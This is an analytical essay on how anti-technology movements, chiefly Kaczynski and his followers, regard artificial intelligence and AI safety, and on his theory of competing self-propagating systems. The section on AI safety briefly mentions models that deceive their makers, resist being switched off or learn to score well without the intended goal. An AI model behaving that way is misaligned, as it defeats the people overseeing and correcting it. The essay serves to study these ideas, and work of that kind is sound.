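# How Anti-Technology Movements Treat Artificial Intelligence and AI Safety

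## Who the anti-technology movements are and what AI safety means

Anti-technology movements are groups and writers who want to end modern technology, or large parts of it. Their other goals vary widely. Some hope for a return to foraging and others for an all-white homeland, and their methods range from books and lawful protest to bombs. Most of them believe that all modern technologies, and the institutions that run them, form one interdependent technological system, so society cannot, for example, keep antibiotics and give up surveillance cameras. Since the 2010s, artificial intelligence (AI) has become one of the main things they criticize.

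AI also has professional critics in the field of AI safety, who do research and policy work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Some of their warnings sound much like anti-technology writing. But many of these critics work for the companies that build the systems, and most expect technological development to continue. It isn't obvious in advance whether someone who wants to end the whole technological system would see them as allies, dupes or servants of that system.

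### What makes a movement anti-technology

A movement's goal determines whether it is anti-technology. In *A Silent Escalation* (2026), Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer in international relations at the University of Bath, describes what scholars call anti-technology extremism as a flexible set of ideas whose ultimate aim is to eradicate technology. He adds that its adherents don't consider every technology equally harmful, which is part of why AI can anger them much more than some other technologies do.

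Most quarrels over technology fall outside this definition. A union that fights a scheduling algorithm wants better terms from an employer, and a town that fights a data centre wants it built elsewhere or not at all. Opposition of this second kind is large. *Beyond Misuse*, an April 2026 article in the counter-terrorism journal CTC Sentinel, cites a count of $98 billion in American data-centre projects that stalled or failed between March and June 2025. Lubrano finds that much of the resistance is peaceful and concerns social and environmental harm. Even the original Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines from 1811, are a doubtful example of an anti-technology movement. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, they first sought negotiation, regulation and protection, and some turned to machine-breaking only after those efforts repeatedly failed.

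Using violence and wanting to end technology are separate things. In April 2026 somebody fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had backed a data centre, and left a note that read "No Data Centers", which is not a demand to end technology. Anti-Tech Revolution, formerly Anti-Tech Resistance, wants to dismantle the whole technological system, and the Lowy Institute describes its means as legal and non-violent.

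### The currents

Theodore Kaczynski, the American former mathematician known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995. The Washington Post and The New York Times jointly published his 35,000-word manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, in September 1995. The FBI arrested him in 1996, and he died in prison in 2023.

The main goal of Kaczynski's followers is an anti-tech revolution that would end the technological system. In *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, Fleming (2024) examined Kaczynski's prison letters and copies of the journals and drafts that the FBI took from his cabin, and concluded that his ideology was fundamentally anti-technological. Kaczynski granted that a rational plan might some day solve environmental problems, but he would still have wanted the system destroyed, because he thought people need hard, real goals and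 that industrial life leaves them only substitutes. His followers have no single position on violence. Kaczynski killed people and justified it, but his manifesto left open whether the revolution itself would involve physical violence. The group Anti-Tech Revolution, which shares its name with his 2016 book, uses only lawful means.

Anarcho-primitivists reject civilisation itself and favour a return to pre-industrial or foraging life. Their best-known writer is the American philosopher John Zerzan. Zerzan (2005), in *Green Anarchy, Primitivism, and the Critique of Technology*, a lecture at the University of Florida, defined civilisation by domestication, the division of labour and industrial technology. The primitivist critique also covers racism, sexism and colonialism. Kaczynski considered these causes distractions and fell out with Zerzan over them. Most primitivists stop well short of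 killing. Zerzan defended Kaczynski as a thinker but objected in 1995 that his mail bombs could easily kill children or postal workers. There may be exceptions. Lubrano (2026), in *War Against Technology*, reports that in April 2026 Italian police arrested a 26-year-old man in Rome with anarcho-primitivist beliefs, allegedly for preparing acts of terrorism. He ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers.

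Insurrectionary anarchists favour immediate attack by small informal groups over building organisations. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Lubrano (2024) explains that they act without leaders. A handful of people who trust each other form an "affinity group", carry out an action and publish a communiqué explaining why, and other groups read it and decide for themselves whether to join in. They target technology alongside governments, prisons and capitalism, and fear that a technological elite is using it to build a "prison-society". They accept violence, mostly against property. Europol attributed 18 of the 28 completed, failed or foiled terrorist attacks in the European Union in 2022 to left-wing and anarchist militants, whose attacks seldom kill anyone. Anarchists do occasionally target people, and in 2012 Italian anarchists shot the head of a nuclear engineering company in the leg.

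The archival evidence is against placing Kaczynski himself in this current, though some accounts do, including HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism*. Fleming found no sign that he had read Bakunin, Kropotkin or the other major anarchists. Kaczynski took the anarchist label because he felt he needed one, and in 2012 he called the choice "a big, big mistake".

Eco-extremism emerged in Mexico in 2011, chiefly through the group Individualists Tending Towards the Wild. Its members endorse indiscriminate violence against civilisation and have no hope of a revolution. They see themselves as nature's revenge on "hypercivilised" humanity and so regard no bystanders as innocent. *On the margins of terrorist propaganda*, a study of everything the group published between 2011 and 2020, finds that the group rejected any attempt to persuade or recruit. Kaczynski repudiated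 the group in 2012. Lubrano's *War Against Technology* counts 48 attacks claimed by eco-extremists and judges that eco-extremism has declined in recent years.

Ecofascists combine the defence of nature with racial or national exclusion. They believe modern technology has weakened the white race by cutting the tie between a people and its land. They accept mass killing, and the men who murdered shoppers and worshippers in Christchurch and El Paso in 2019 and in Buffalo in 2022 all wrote about the environment in their manifestos. Madsen (2026) notes in *Ecofascist and Nihilistic Extremism* that it is disputed how seriously to take these environmental claims. One reason for doubt is that the attackers targeted the same people as other far-right terrorists and did not attack pipelines or dams. However, Lubrano connects some attacks on 5G phone masts with the far right, so the hostility to technology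 is sometimes more than rhetoric. Kaczynski rejected ecofascism and wrote an essay against it in 2020.

Neo-Luddites are a loosely connected group of people who refuse or resist particular modern technologies, mostly without violence. The American writer Chellis Glendinning wrote a manifesto for them in 1990. She proposed dismantling nuclear, chemical and electromagnetic technologies and genetic engineering, and looking for new tools on a local scale. Her proposal covers a large part of the technological system but not all of it, so neo-Luddism is a borderline case under the definition. A neo-Luddite congress met in a Quaker hall in Ohio in 1996, and its manifesto, which the author Kirkpatrick Sale did much to write, described neo-Luddites as people who reject violent action.

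Fleming distinguishes Kaczynski from the many green anarchists and ecofascists who oppose technology because of something else they value. A green anarchist might accept machines that seemed to favour equality and harmony with nature, and an ecofascist might accept machines that stayed under his own nation's control. No such change would have persuaded Kaczynski. Extending this distinction to AI safety is an inference, but a fairly safe one. A system that reliably did what its owners intended would answer none of Kaczynski's complaints, and it would make the anarchist's complaint worse if its owner were a police force.

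### Three kinds of threat

In *Stop the Machines*, an essay that introduces his book of the same name, Lubrano (2025) also finds three recurring themes in the fears behind two centuries of resistance to technology.

The first is a threat to material security, meaning people's work and livelihoods. *Beyond Misuse* cites a warning by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate about half of junior office jobs in fields such as law and finance in one to five years. In a Washington talk reported by The National (2025), Lubrano mentioned disruption to labour along with AI's burden on energy grids and the environment.

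He next lists ontological security, his term for people's sense of who they are and of their connection to each other and to nature. Technology can erode this without causing anyone financial loss. *Beyond Misuse*, which builds on Lubrano's scheme, gives the example of the algorithms that choose what people see online. According to research it cites, these have displaced schools and families as the main influence on how adolescents form an identity.

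The existential threat is a danger to humanity's survival. With AI, the fear is that people will build systems more capable than themselves, lose control of them and die out. Lubrano links this threat to the violent strain of anti-technology thought, whose followers see the existence of modern technology as an intolerable threat and have given up on regulating it.

Older machines tended to raise one of these fears more than the others. The power loom, for example, mainly threatened weavers' wages. AI raises all three, sometimes through a single product. The same chatbot can do a junior lawyer's work and keep a lonely teenager company, and some of the people who build it describe it as a step towards machines that nobody could control. Lubrano adds that AI is a convenient symbol of the entire system because it represents the merging of digital, physical and biological technologies. *Beyond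 Misuse* also points to the speed of adoption. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months, while retraining schemes, courts and regulators take years to respond, and people who see no legitimate way to get redress may seek it illegitimately.

This theory describes grievances but is a poor predictor of who will act on them. *Beyond Misuse* acknowledges this limit, noting that hundreds of millions of people feel some of these anxieties, while fewer than a handful of alleged attackers had acted on them when it was published. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* also finds that the sources of grievance span the political spectrum, well beyond the far left and far right.

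The word "existential" is also ambiguous. An AI safety researcher who calls AI an existential threat usually means that a badly made system might kill everyone or take control permanently. For a strict opponent of technology, a well-made system could be just as bad, because it would destroy what is left of wild nature and human freedom even if it worked perfectly. The two can therefore agree that AI is an existential threat but want opposite things done about it.

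### AI safety and the people who do it

AI safety deals with harms ranging from a model helping somebody build a weapon to a model pursuing aims of its own and resisting attempts to switch it off. Alignment is the part of the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. This is hard because engineers train modern systems on examples and feedback rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and a system can learn to score well in training without picking up the goal its makers intended.

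Alignment researchers at AI companies work directly on how models are trained. They look for deception or other bad behaviour in new models, and may advise on whether a model is fit for release. Their employers sell the technology they worry about, which will matter to anyone inclined to call them servants of the system.

Independent researchers and evaluators work in universities, non-profit organisations and government institutes. They test models for dangerous abilities and check the companies' safety claims. They are freer to publish bad news, though they often need a company's permission to examine its models closely.

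Policy specialists draft laws, technical standards and international agreements. Some hope to slow development down; others mainly want rules about testing and disclosure.

Pause campaigners, including the well-known groups PauseAI and Stop AI, protest and lobby to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. The Lowy Institute treats both groups as expressions of genuine public concern and distinguishes them from extremism and from groups that want to dismantle the technological system.

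Most people in AI safety want advanced technology to continue once it is safe. Their work suggests this, since it would be odd to spend a career making powerful machines do what people intend while hoping that nobody ever builds one. Pause campaigners are a harder case, but a pause is temporary, at least in principle, and even campaigners who would permanently ban the most powerful systems usually don't object to vaccines or the electricity grid. Anti-tech writing calls all this work "reform", a term it rarely uses as praise and applies to any attempt to correct technology's harms while keeping the technological system.

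### Ally, dupe or servant of the system

An ally shares a movement's goal or helps achieve it. Good evidence of an alliance would be a joint campaign, an endorsement, or a statement that safety researchers' success would bring the end of the system closer. A quotation isn't enough, because an anti-tech writer can cite an AI researcher's warning about extinction as a damaging admission, without any sympathy for the researcher.

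Friendly behaviour also calls for some suspicion, as Kaczynski's papers show. In the 1970s he wrote to the environmental group Friends of the Earth, hoping to meet people who shared his views on technology, though he wrote in his journal that he didn't think such organisations did any good. Later he wrote strategic advice for Earth First!, a radical group that sabotaged logging, which Fleming reads as an attempt to shift the group's focus from wilderness to technology. His 2016 book allows cooperation with radical environmentalists, provided that his followers understand that its sole purpose is "to win advantages for anti-tech". A movement that applied this rule to campaigners for an AI pause would treat them as temporarily useful allies who were mistaken about the aim.

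A dupe helps the thing they sincerely fear. To classify safety researchers as dupes, a movement has to believe both that they mean what they say and that their work strengthens the system anyway, perhaps by making AI tolerable enough to spread. The second belief alone doesn't make them dupes, because a servant also strengthens the system.

A servant of the system knows what they are working for, so the evidence that a movement sees safety researchers this way is a text claiming that the researchers understand the effect of their work and do it for money, status or power. Insurrectionary anarchists already believe that a technological elite is building a prison-society on purpose, so one might guess that they would see company safety staff as part of it. A guess based on a movement's theory is weaker evidence than a sentence in a communiqué. An unexplained attack on an AI company is weaker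 still, because burning a data centre shows what the attackers think of data centres but not what they think of the alignment researchers whose models run there.

A movement may also welcome a campaigner outside an AI company while despising a safety researcher who works inside it. But the eco-extremists in Mexico declared that they drew no line between the innocent and the guilty, and on that view a safety researcher's intentions would make no difference.

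## AI in Kaczynski's later theory of the technological system

In his 1995 manifesto, Kaczynski warned about what would happen if computer scientists built machines more capable than people. Humanity would either drift into depending on the machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide, or become unnecessary to a small elite that controlled them. In paragraph 121, he argued that society can't keep only the good parts of technology, because even advanced medicine depends on computer science, chemistry and a rich industrial economy.

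In 1995, Kaczynski was unsure how the elite would treat everyone else. It might exterminate them or, if it was soft-hearted, keep them fed, healthy and busy with hobbies, much as people keep domestic animals. His later theory rules out the second outcome. In *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself*, Kaczynski (2011) argued that competition between organisations determines such outcomes, whatever the people inside them would prefer. He revised the essay as the second chapter of his 2016 book, *Anti-Tech Revolution* (second edition, 2020). Most anti-tech groups now draw on the book's version of the theory.

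Kaczynski begins the chapter by admitting that he is going "out on a limb" and that a rational person could disagree. He writes that he can't prove his propositions but finds them plausible and consistent with the way organisms and human organisations behave.

### The kingdoms in the forest

Kaczynski defines a self-propagating system as anything that tends to promote its own survival and spread, either by growing in size or power or by giving rise to new systems that share some of its traits. Examples include wolf packs, beehives, nations, companies, churches and schools of thought. These systems can compete without intending to, just as plants compete for ground and the ones that spread best cover the field. Kaczynski means competition between companies or states in this sense, and he allows that purely machine-based systems could one day compete too.

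Kaczynski starts from what he admits is a tautology: the systems best suited to surviving and spreading tend to survive and spread better than the rest. His theory goes beyond the tautology by considering the period over which selection acts. The habits that would serve a company best over thirty years may differ from those that get it through the next five years of competition, and it has to survive those five years first. So in the short term, selection favours systems that pursue immediate advantage "with little or no regard for long-term consequences".

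Kaczynski illustrates this with several small, rival kingdoms that share a forested region. The kingdoms that clear the most land grow the most food, support the most people and so have the strongest armies. If one king sees that losing the forest will eventually ruin the region and limits felling, his kingdom will have fewer soldiers than its neighbours, and they will conquer it. Only the kingdoms that cut recklessly remain, and in time the loss of the forest causes an ecological disaster that destroys them all. This would happen even if every king foresaw it, because those who limited felling would be conquered. In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, a critique of Kaczynski, the philosopher Ole Martin Moen (2019) describes the process as an arms race that weeds out moderates.

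Kaczynski thought something similar, though more complicated, probably contributed to the fall of the Classic Maya, but he conceded that clear historical examples are hard to find. The 2011 essay also has a financial version, which he offered tentatively because he knew little economics. Two savings banks compete for the same depositors during a property boom. One invests heavily in property, which lets it pay higher interest and take most of the other's customers. The cautious bank may go out of business, and when the boom ends a few years later, the reckless bank goes broke.

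Kaczynski wrote about kingdoms and banks, but his example is easy to extrapolate to AI developers. In the AI version, several companies of equal size train ever more powerful models. One of them holds back each new model for six months to test whether it deceives its makers or would help someone build a weapon. Its rivals sell their models during those months, spend the revenue on more chips and hire away some of its engineers, so the careful company is further behind when the next generation of models arrives. After a few rounds, the leading companies are the ones that tested least. If an untested model then causes a catastrophe, the careful company suffers along with everyone else.

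The parallel holds only if caution puts a developer at a severe disadvantage. The prudent king loses his kingdom, but a prudent company may lose only some growth. Suppose two developers start at the same size, and the careless one doubles every year while the careful one grows by 80 per cent. The careless developer is about 1.7 times as large as the other after five years and about 2.9 times as large after ten. The careful developer is then seriously behind, but it still exists and is still large. To get the forest result, something must eliminate careful developers as conquest eliminates prudent kingdoms. For example, investors might abandon any company that falls behind, or a lead in AI might itself let the leader shut out its rivals.

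It also matters who suffers from the recklessness. When the property boom ends, the reckless bank fails, and a cautious rival that has survived can win its depositors back. When the forest is gone, everybody starves, including those who were cautious. AI can fail in both ways. A model that deletes a customer's files drives customers away from its maker, so companies have a competitive reason to prevent this. They have no such reason to prevent a disaster that would destroy careful and careless companies alike, since nobody would be left to switch suppliers. If Kaczynski's theory is right, AI companies should be quite good at preventing the first kind of failure and bad at preventing the second.

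### Dependence on a larger system

Selection also makes self-propagating systems dependent on the larger system they belong to. Kaczynski argues that as long as the larger system stays stable, an organisation that devotes resources to preparing for its collapse is at a disadvantage against one that devotes everything to present opportunities. He illustrates this with gills. Gills would have helped early land vertebrates if they ever had to return to the water, but they were a useless burden on land, so animals that lost them outcompeted those that kept them. Whales descend from the animals that lost their gills, so they drown if they stay underwater too long.

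Kaczynski asks readers to apply this with common sense. A band of hunter-gatherers can usually survive the break-up of its tribe, because the tribe is loosely organised and the band never relied on it much. But trade unions could not outlive industrial society, and predators would soon kill off domestic sheep without people to protect them.

AI fits the proposition well, although this is again an extrapolation. An insurer might keep a department of people who can assess claims without its AI system, as a fallback. A competitor that closes its own department saves the salaries and can charge less. Ten years later, the competitor's skilled people have retired, nobody has trained replacements, and it couldn't give up the AI without going out of business. In the manifesto, Kaczynski also predicted that people would drift into dependence without ever deciding to hand power to machines, but he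 attributed this to the quality of the machines' decisions. Competition would produce the same dependence even if the machines were slightly worse than people, provided they were cheap enough.

The proposition also helps with a difficulty in his claim that the parts of modern technology are inseparable. One technology can depend on another without the reverse being true. AI can't exist without chip factories and power stations, but both operated for decades without modern AI, so a society could in principle give up AI and keep them. If Kaczynski is right about dependence, giving up AI becomes harder every year as companies and governments reorganise their work around it. This claim is easier to defend than the one in paragraph 121, but it is also weaker, because it implies that people could still separate AI from the rest of technology if they acted early enough.

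### A few global competitors

In the last step of his argument, Kaczynski says that transport and communication limit the size of a self-propagating system, because it can't operate over a region unless it can quickly learn what is happening in every part of it and respond. The Plains Indians, who had horses and open country, could hold much larger territories than people who travelled on foot. Because transport is now fast and communication almost instant between any two places on Earth, he concludes that selection will concentrate most power in a fairly small number of systems that span the globe. Small competitors could challenge them by forming a coalition, but a coalition with worldwide influence would be another global system.

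He expects the rivalry between these systems to wreck the planet, for two reasons. First, complex life has adapted to conditions that have stayed within certain limits for hundreds of millions of years, and a few reckless competitors with modern technology will probably push conditions far outside those limits. Second, researchers who study industrial accidents expect catastrophic breakdowns in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a failure in one part spreads quickly to the others. He argues that fast global communication has tightly coupled a world that was already complex. He considers whether a single winner or a treaty among the leaders could end the rivalry, but thinks any such peace would be unstable.

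Kaczynski insists that the destructive tendency has nothing to do with flaws peculiar to human beings, and would persist if people cured themselves of those flaws or were replaced by intelligent machines. This is the most important claim in the chapter for anyone who hopes that a wise AI might rescue humanity from its own short-sightedness. Even a machine with excellent foresight would be in the position of the prudent king.

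Kaczynski called it nearly certain that unchecked technological development would devastate living things at least about as badly as the event that killed the dinosaurs. He also thought it would probably leave the Earth uninhabitable for all complex life, but described this as an unproven personal opinion. When people asked him why anyone should overthrow a system that was going to destroy itself, he answered that the longer it lasts, the less there will be left to save.

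### Why people would become superfluous

Kaczynski predicts that the technological system will collapse, which is one of his answers to the "techies", his name for technologists who expect a technological utopia within decades. His chief example is the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who wrote that people will be able to live as long as they want. In *The techies' wet-dreams*, the part of the chapter about them, Kaczynski (2016) also argues that they would be disappointed even if the system survived. For this argument, he supposes that it lasts indefinitely and that engineers learn within decades to preserve bodies, merge people with machines and copy minds into computers.

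His first premise is that governments, companies and other self-propagating systems take care of people only to the extent that doing so benefits the system. He points out that the world's most powerful organisations could already give everyone enough food, shelter and medical care if they devoted themselves to the task, but they never do. Governments that support very old people, severely disabled people and prisoners serving life sentences are obvious counter-examples. Kaczynski replies that these governments still need everybody else. Most people feel compassion for the weak and, more importantly, expect to be old or ill themselves one day, so they would bitterly resent a system that they thought would discard them. Once a government no longer needs the majority either, their resentment matters to it only as a risk of rebellion.

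Kaczynski next argues that to keep their place, people have to offer a better balance of benefit to cost than any machine that could replace them. People need food, clothing, housing, education, entertainment, discipline and medical care, and they spend much of their time asleep or resting, while a machine runs almost continuously, stopping occasionally for repair. People who merely matched a machine's work would therefore lose their place to it.

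Kaczynski's premise is compatible with the economic principle of comparative advantage, though it depends on machines becoming plentiful as well as capable. An economist might object that, under this principle, people could stay employed even if machines were better at everything. As long as machines are scarce, it is more profitable to use them where their lead is greatest and leave other work to people. But the principle doesn't guarantee that people's wages would cover their food, and they may well not if owners can build additional machines cheaply.

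He then argues that machines need only outperform people in the technical decisions on which the short-term survival and growth of the dominant systems depend. They need not surpass people in general intelligence. Nor need they understand art, hold an intelligent conversation or show tact, because nobody would need these skills in a world that was getting rid of people anyway. Competition then favours the systems that stop supporting people, perhaps in stages to keep the risk of rebellion low.

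As evidence that this has begun, Kaczynski cites cuts to pensions and benefits in Europe and the United States, and rising American poverty. This evidence isn't strong, because most of the newspaper reports he relies on date from the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments would have been cutting budgets with or without intelligent machines. In a later revision of his notes, he cites a report of the first big rise in American household incomes since 2007. He attributes the rise to the economic cycle, but doesn't consider that the cycle might also explain the earlier fall.

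The weakest step in the argument is from "useless" to "eliminated". People who have lost their jobs may still have votes and property, and they may still make up the army. If machines made an economy a hundred times larger, feeding and housing everyone at today's standard would take at most 1 per cent of its output. A state could sustain this expense for a long time unless its rivals were very close behind and ruthless enough to exploit it. The soft-hearted elite described in the manifesto would then be possible again, and Kaczynski can exclude it only by assuming competition so fierce that even a small expense would put a state at a serious disadvantage.

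### Hybrids and uploaded minds

Techies reply that people will keep up with machines by merging with them. Kaczynski accepts that this may be possible but applies the same test to the hybrid's parts. The hybrid will keep its biological component only until an artificial one offers a better balance of benefits and drawbacks, and then it will be a machine. Even if the biological component survives, competition will strip out whatever makes it less useful. He lists love, compassion, ethical feelings, aesthetic appreciation and the desire for freedom as likely losses. The resulting being would be alive in some sense but alien to anybody now living.

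Kaczynski seriously doubts that engineers will ever copy a brain accurately enough for the copy to work as a duplicate, but he grants the possibility for the sake of argument and applies the same reasoning to uploaded minds as to hybrids. He argues that a copied mind would have to remain more useful than software not derived from a human mind, and that it could do so only by changing until it had nothing in common with the original. Someone who uploaded their mind in the hope of living forever would therefore, in effect, have started a line of competing programs.

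He adds that few of those programs would last. Only a tiny percentage of species that ever lived have descendants today, and he expects human-derived machines and minds to fare no better. He thinks they might do even worse, because rapid environmental change speeds up extinction and the techies themselves predict explosive technological change. He concedes in a note that he has no explicit authority for this claim about extinction and is "betting" that most evolutionary biologists would agree.

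The extinction argument is less rigorous than the rest. Species die out for many reasons, and a program that can copy itself, store backups and rewrite its own code has options that trilobites did not. But the point about hybrids doesn't depend on that argument. Anyone who thinks that merging with machines will keep people competitive needs to explain why the human part would remain useful enough to keep, because under Kaczynski's theory our wanting to keep it is not a reason that it would survive.

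He explains the techies' confidence as a religion, which he calls "Technianity". The Singularity, the moment at which technological progress is supposed to become explosive, stands in for Judgement Day, and the techies are the elect who receive eternal life. He mocks them, but he calls them entirely sincere in believing that organisations like Singularity University, a Californian institution that trains entrepreneurs, can guide technology towards a good future. In a note he adds the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to work on alignment. In this passage he treats people close to AI safety as dupes, though in his theory competition produces the same result whatever the people involved believe.

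### Strong AI

Kaczynski's argument about superfluous people does not depend on "strong AI", by which he meant artificial devices whose general intelligence surpasses that of humans. He had little doubt that engineers could build such devices, given enough time and resources, though perhaps not as soon as Kurzweil predicted. But he seriously doubted that the world's leading self-propagating systems would ever need strong AI, and if they didn't, he saw no reason to assume that they would pay for it.

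By late 2026 this doubt looks mistaken, at least about funding. The largest American and Chinese technology companies are spending heavily on systems meant to do almost any intellectual task, and several openly aim to surpass human ability. Capabilities have grown with the spending, and AI systems now carry out long, skilled tasks in programming and mathematics with little supervision. They are less dependable in open-ended research and in judging the quality of their own work, so it is arguable whether anyone has yet built strong AI in Kaczynski's sense.

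Kaczynski's theory predicts the investment in strong AI better than his note does. Each company fears that a rival with stronger AI will overtake it, and governments have similar fears about each other. Competition for short-term advantage is then enough to produce the investment, even if nobody needs strong AI for any other purpose, just as the kings in the forest had no need for a treeless country.

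Kaczynski claimed that his argument about superfluous people doesn't require strong AI ever to exist. This is logically correct, because the argument requires only machines that make better technical decisions. The mistake in the note therefore does little to weaken his argument, and more general machines would, if anything, make his conclusion easier to reach. The technology has not developed as he expected, though. Conversation and picture-making, which he thought the machines could do without, were among the first abilities that AI companies sold to the public, because their customers were still people.

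### Is collapse inevitable?

The economist Robin Hanson wrote one of the few detailed critiques of the theory, a blog post called *Kaczynski's Collapse Theory*. He first objects to the premise that competitors can't afford to prepare for rare disasters, which he says "seems crazy". Most of the large competing systems we know of spend a lot on such preparation. Banks hold reserves and hospitals keep generators, for example, and these expenses have not driven them out of business.

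Hanson's second objection is that the parts of the world economy have affected one another for centuries, yet the economy has grown enormously in that time and has never fallen by half. A total collapse would take at least thirty halvings in a row. Thirty halvings divide a quantity by about a billion, so a world population of eight billion would shrink to seven or eight people. Hanson also says that Kaczynski's claim should be easy to test on small, complex systems of competitors, and that he knows of no test that supports it.

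The historical record is good evidence against the idea that global competition reliably brings collapse. Losing half the economy would have left billions of witnesses, so the lack of such a collapse in the record can't be explained by nobody being left to notice it. The record is weaker evidence about new technologies. Kaczynski himself wrote that instant worldwide communication was recent and that its full effects had yet to appear, and autonomous machines are more recent still. But their newness shows only that collapse remains possible, and his argument needed it to be close to certain.

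Kaczynski's theory can allow for some preparation and still partly hold. A hospital generator protects against a power cut of a few hours, but it depends on the larger system to deliver more diesel soon. His proposition about dependence concerns the loss of that larger system, which hardly any company prepares for. He also acknowledged one successful case of worldwide restraint, the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, and attributed its success to the chemicals' minor economic importance. These points suggest a more modest theory in which competitors do take precautions, but mainly cheap ones against familiar dangers.

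Hanson thinks that if the danger comes from tight global connections, as Kaczynski believes, it would be better to divide the world into a dozen mostly isolated regions than to bring civilisation down. Kaczynski could answer that the isolation wouldn't last, because any region that quietly resumed trade with another would gain an advantage. That is a fair point, but it applies at least as strongly to his own remedy, because a region that rebuilt its industry after an anti-tech revolution would gain a much larger advantage over neighbours that hadn't.

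None of this affects the argument about superfluous people, which Hanson doesn't attack. He credits Kaczynski with noticing that futurists who expect to live for a thousand years too easily presume they will still be needed in a competitive, fast-changing world. Someone can therefore reject the prediction of collapse and still accept the argument about superfluous people, which is the part of the theory that matters most for AI.

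### Cells in a body and a handful of firms

Kaczynski raised a good objection to his own theory. A mammal's body consists of an immense number of cells, each a self-propagating system, and except in cancer they work together without an outside threat to make them, so perhaps companies and states could work together this way too.

He answers that the cooperation among an animal's cells took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. If each generation lasts for a time d, a line of animals that reaches generation N has passed tests of survival over (N − 1)d and over every shorter period. Living mammals come from lines that have passed millions of such tests, short and long, and that is how they acquired the mechanisms that keep their cells from competing destructively.

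Global systems can't go through the same process, for two reasons. First, a species usually has millions of individuals in each generation, but plausible contenders for world dominance will number in the dozens, or possibly the hundreds. Second, when one animal dies the rest carry on, but the breakdown of a single global system may shake all the others, so the world could run out of trials after only a few errors. Kaczynski adds that species with a small number of large animals have been more vulnerable to extinction than species with many small ones.

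This is a persuasive account of why a peaceful world order won't evolve by accident, but it has little bearing on whether people could design one. On that question, Kaczynski relies on a different argument from the book's first chapter, that nobody can predict a complex society well enough to steer it.

The small number of competitors also creates a problem for his own theory. If selection works badly among a few dozen contenders, it isn't obvious why it would reliably eliminate the ones with foresight. Population geneticists have a rule of thumb that applies loosely to companies. Selection reliably outweighs luck only when a trait's advantage is larger than about one divided by twice the breeding population. That threshold is 0.00005 per cent in a population of a million, but around 5 per cent among ten AI developers. Below that, a lucky research bet or a founder's temperament would probably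 matter more.

Kaczynski has a partial defence. Removing a trait takes far less selection than building something as complex as an immune system, and today's giants already survived an earlier contest among thousands of smaller firms, which may have made them ruthless before they became global. Still, the numbers support the same conclusion as the ozone treaty. Competition among a handful of developers should discourage precautions that put a developer at a large disadvantage, such as holding a model back for six months, but often leave in place those that carry little disadvantage. It might even leave room to support people who no longer do anything useful, if that took only 1 per cent of a very large output.

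### What would follow if he were right

Someone could accept Kaczynski's forecast without accepting his conclusion. Moen objects that he counts technology's harms but not benefits such as antibiotics, vaccines and a global life expectancy that has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century. How much this matters depends on how certain the forecast is. If technology were sure to end in extinction, two centuries of better health would not make up for the loss of humanity's future. But if extinction is only one of several possible outcomes, the benefits have to be weighed too, along with the deaths that would follow from abandoning modern farming and medicine.

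John Jacobi, a writer who once worked with Kaczynski politically and whom Kaczynski later renounced, reviewed a pre-release copy of the book. He found the theory of self-propagating systems convincing and very close to what scholars of cultural evolution say. But he thought it undermined the rest of the book, which sets out rules for planning a revolution, because if nobody can steer a complex society, nobody can steer a revolutionary movement through one. Kaczynski tried to avoid this problem by choosing a single irreversible goal, reasoning that destroying the technological system once would take less foresight than guiding it forever. Jacobi agreed that a collapsed industrial base could take several decades to several hundred years to rebuild, but he doubted that any group could hold to the plan long enough to cause the collapse.

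## The argument that AI safety cannot work and helps the system survive

If competition pushes AI developers to neglect safety, an obvious response is to pay people to work on it. Kaczynski dismisses this idea in about a sentence near the end of the first chapter of *Anti-Tech Revolution*. He ridicules technophiles for creating a "Singularity Institute" to make sure that artificial intelligence is "friendly" to humans, and writes that they won't succeed because competition for power will shape the technology.

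"Friendly AI" was an early name for what researchers now call alignment, so Kaczynski knew that people were working on the problem. He did not examine their work, and he relied on articles in Time and The New York Times for his account of the institute. The book's index and list of works cited include neither the institute's later name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, nor the name of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the danger of uncontrollable AI to a wide audience.

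Anyone who wants Kaczynski's full case against AI safety therefore has to build it out of what he wrote about reform in general. That step is an inference, though a short one, and some anti-tech organisations now reject reform on similar grounds. The case has four premises:

1. No one can steer a society's long-term development.
2. Agreements to restrain dangerous competition are hard to make and do not last.
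3. Repairing technology's harms removes people's reasons to reject it.
4. An AI that works as intended still ends human freedom.

If the first two claims are true, AI safety will eventually fail. If the third is true, AI safety also does harm in the meantime by helping the technological system survive. If the fourth is true, even success would be little better than failure.

### Premise 1: no one can steer a society

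Kaczynski supports the first premise with a long list of plans that went wrong. Otto von Bismarck unified Germany and held back its democratisation, but the state he built collapsed in a war that would have horrified him. American reformers won Prohibition, which cut drinking by about 60 or 70 per cent but also made criminal gangs rich. Kaczynski's closest parallel to AI is Atoms for Peace, the programme that President Eisenhower announced in 1953 to share nuclear technology for peaceful uses. The United States supplied Iran with such technology in the early 1970s, and has spent much of this century trying to stop it from building a bomb.

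A list of failures can't show that every plan fails. Kaczynski mentions at least three categories of exceptions in a note, but he says they have little relevance and refers the reader to one of his letters for them.

His theoretical argument is better and comes from the mathematics of chaos. In one example, a sequence starts with a number x₀ between 0 and 1 and follows the rule xₙ₊₁ = A·xₙ(1 − xₙ), where A is 3.7. The rule is simple and involves no chance, but a tiny error in x₀ grows until the forecast is worthless. Each extra decimal place of accuracy in x₀ extends the forecast by only six or seven terms. Kaczynski thinks it is safe to assume that a modern society has chaotic parts that can affect the whole. Better computers wouldn't solve the problem, because they belong to the society and make it more complex, and because a forecast may change the behaviour it predicts.

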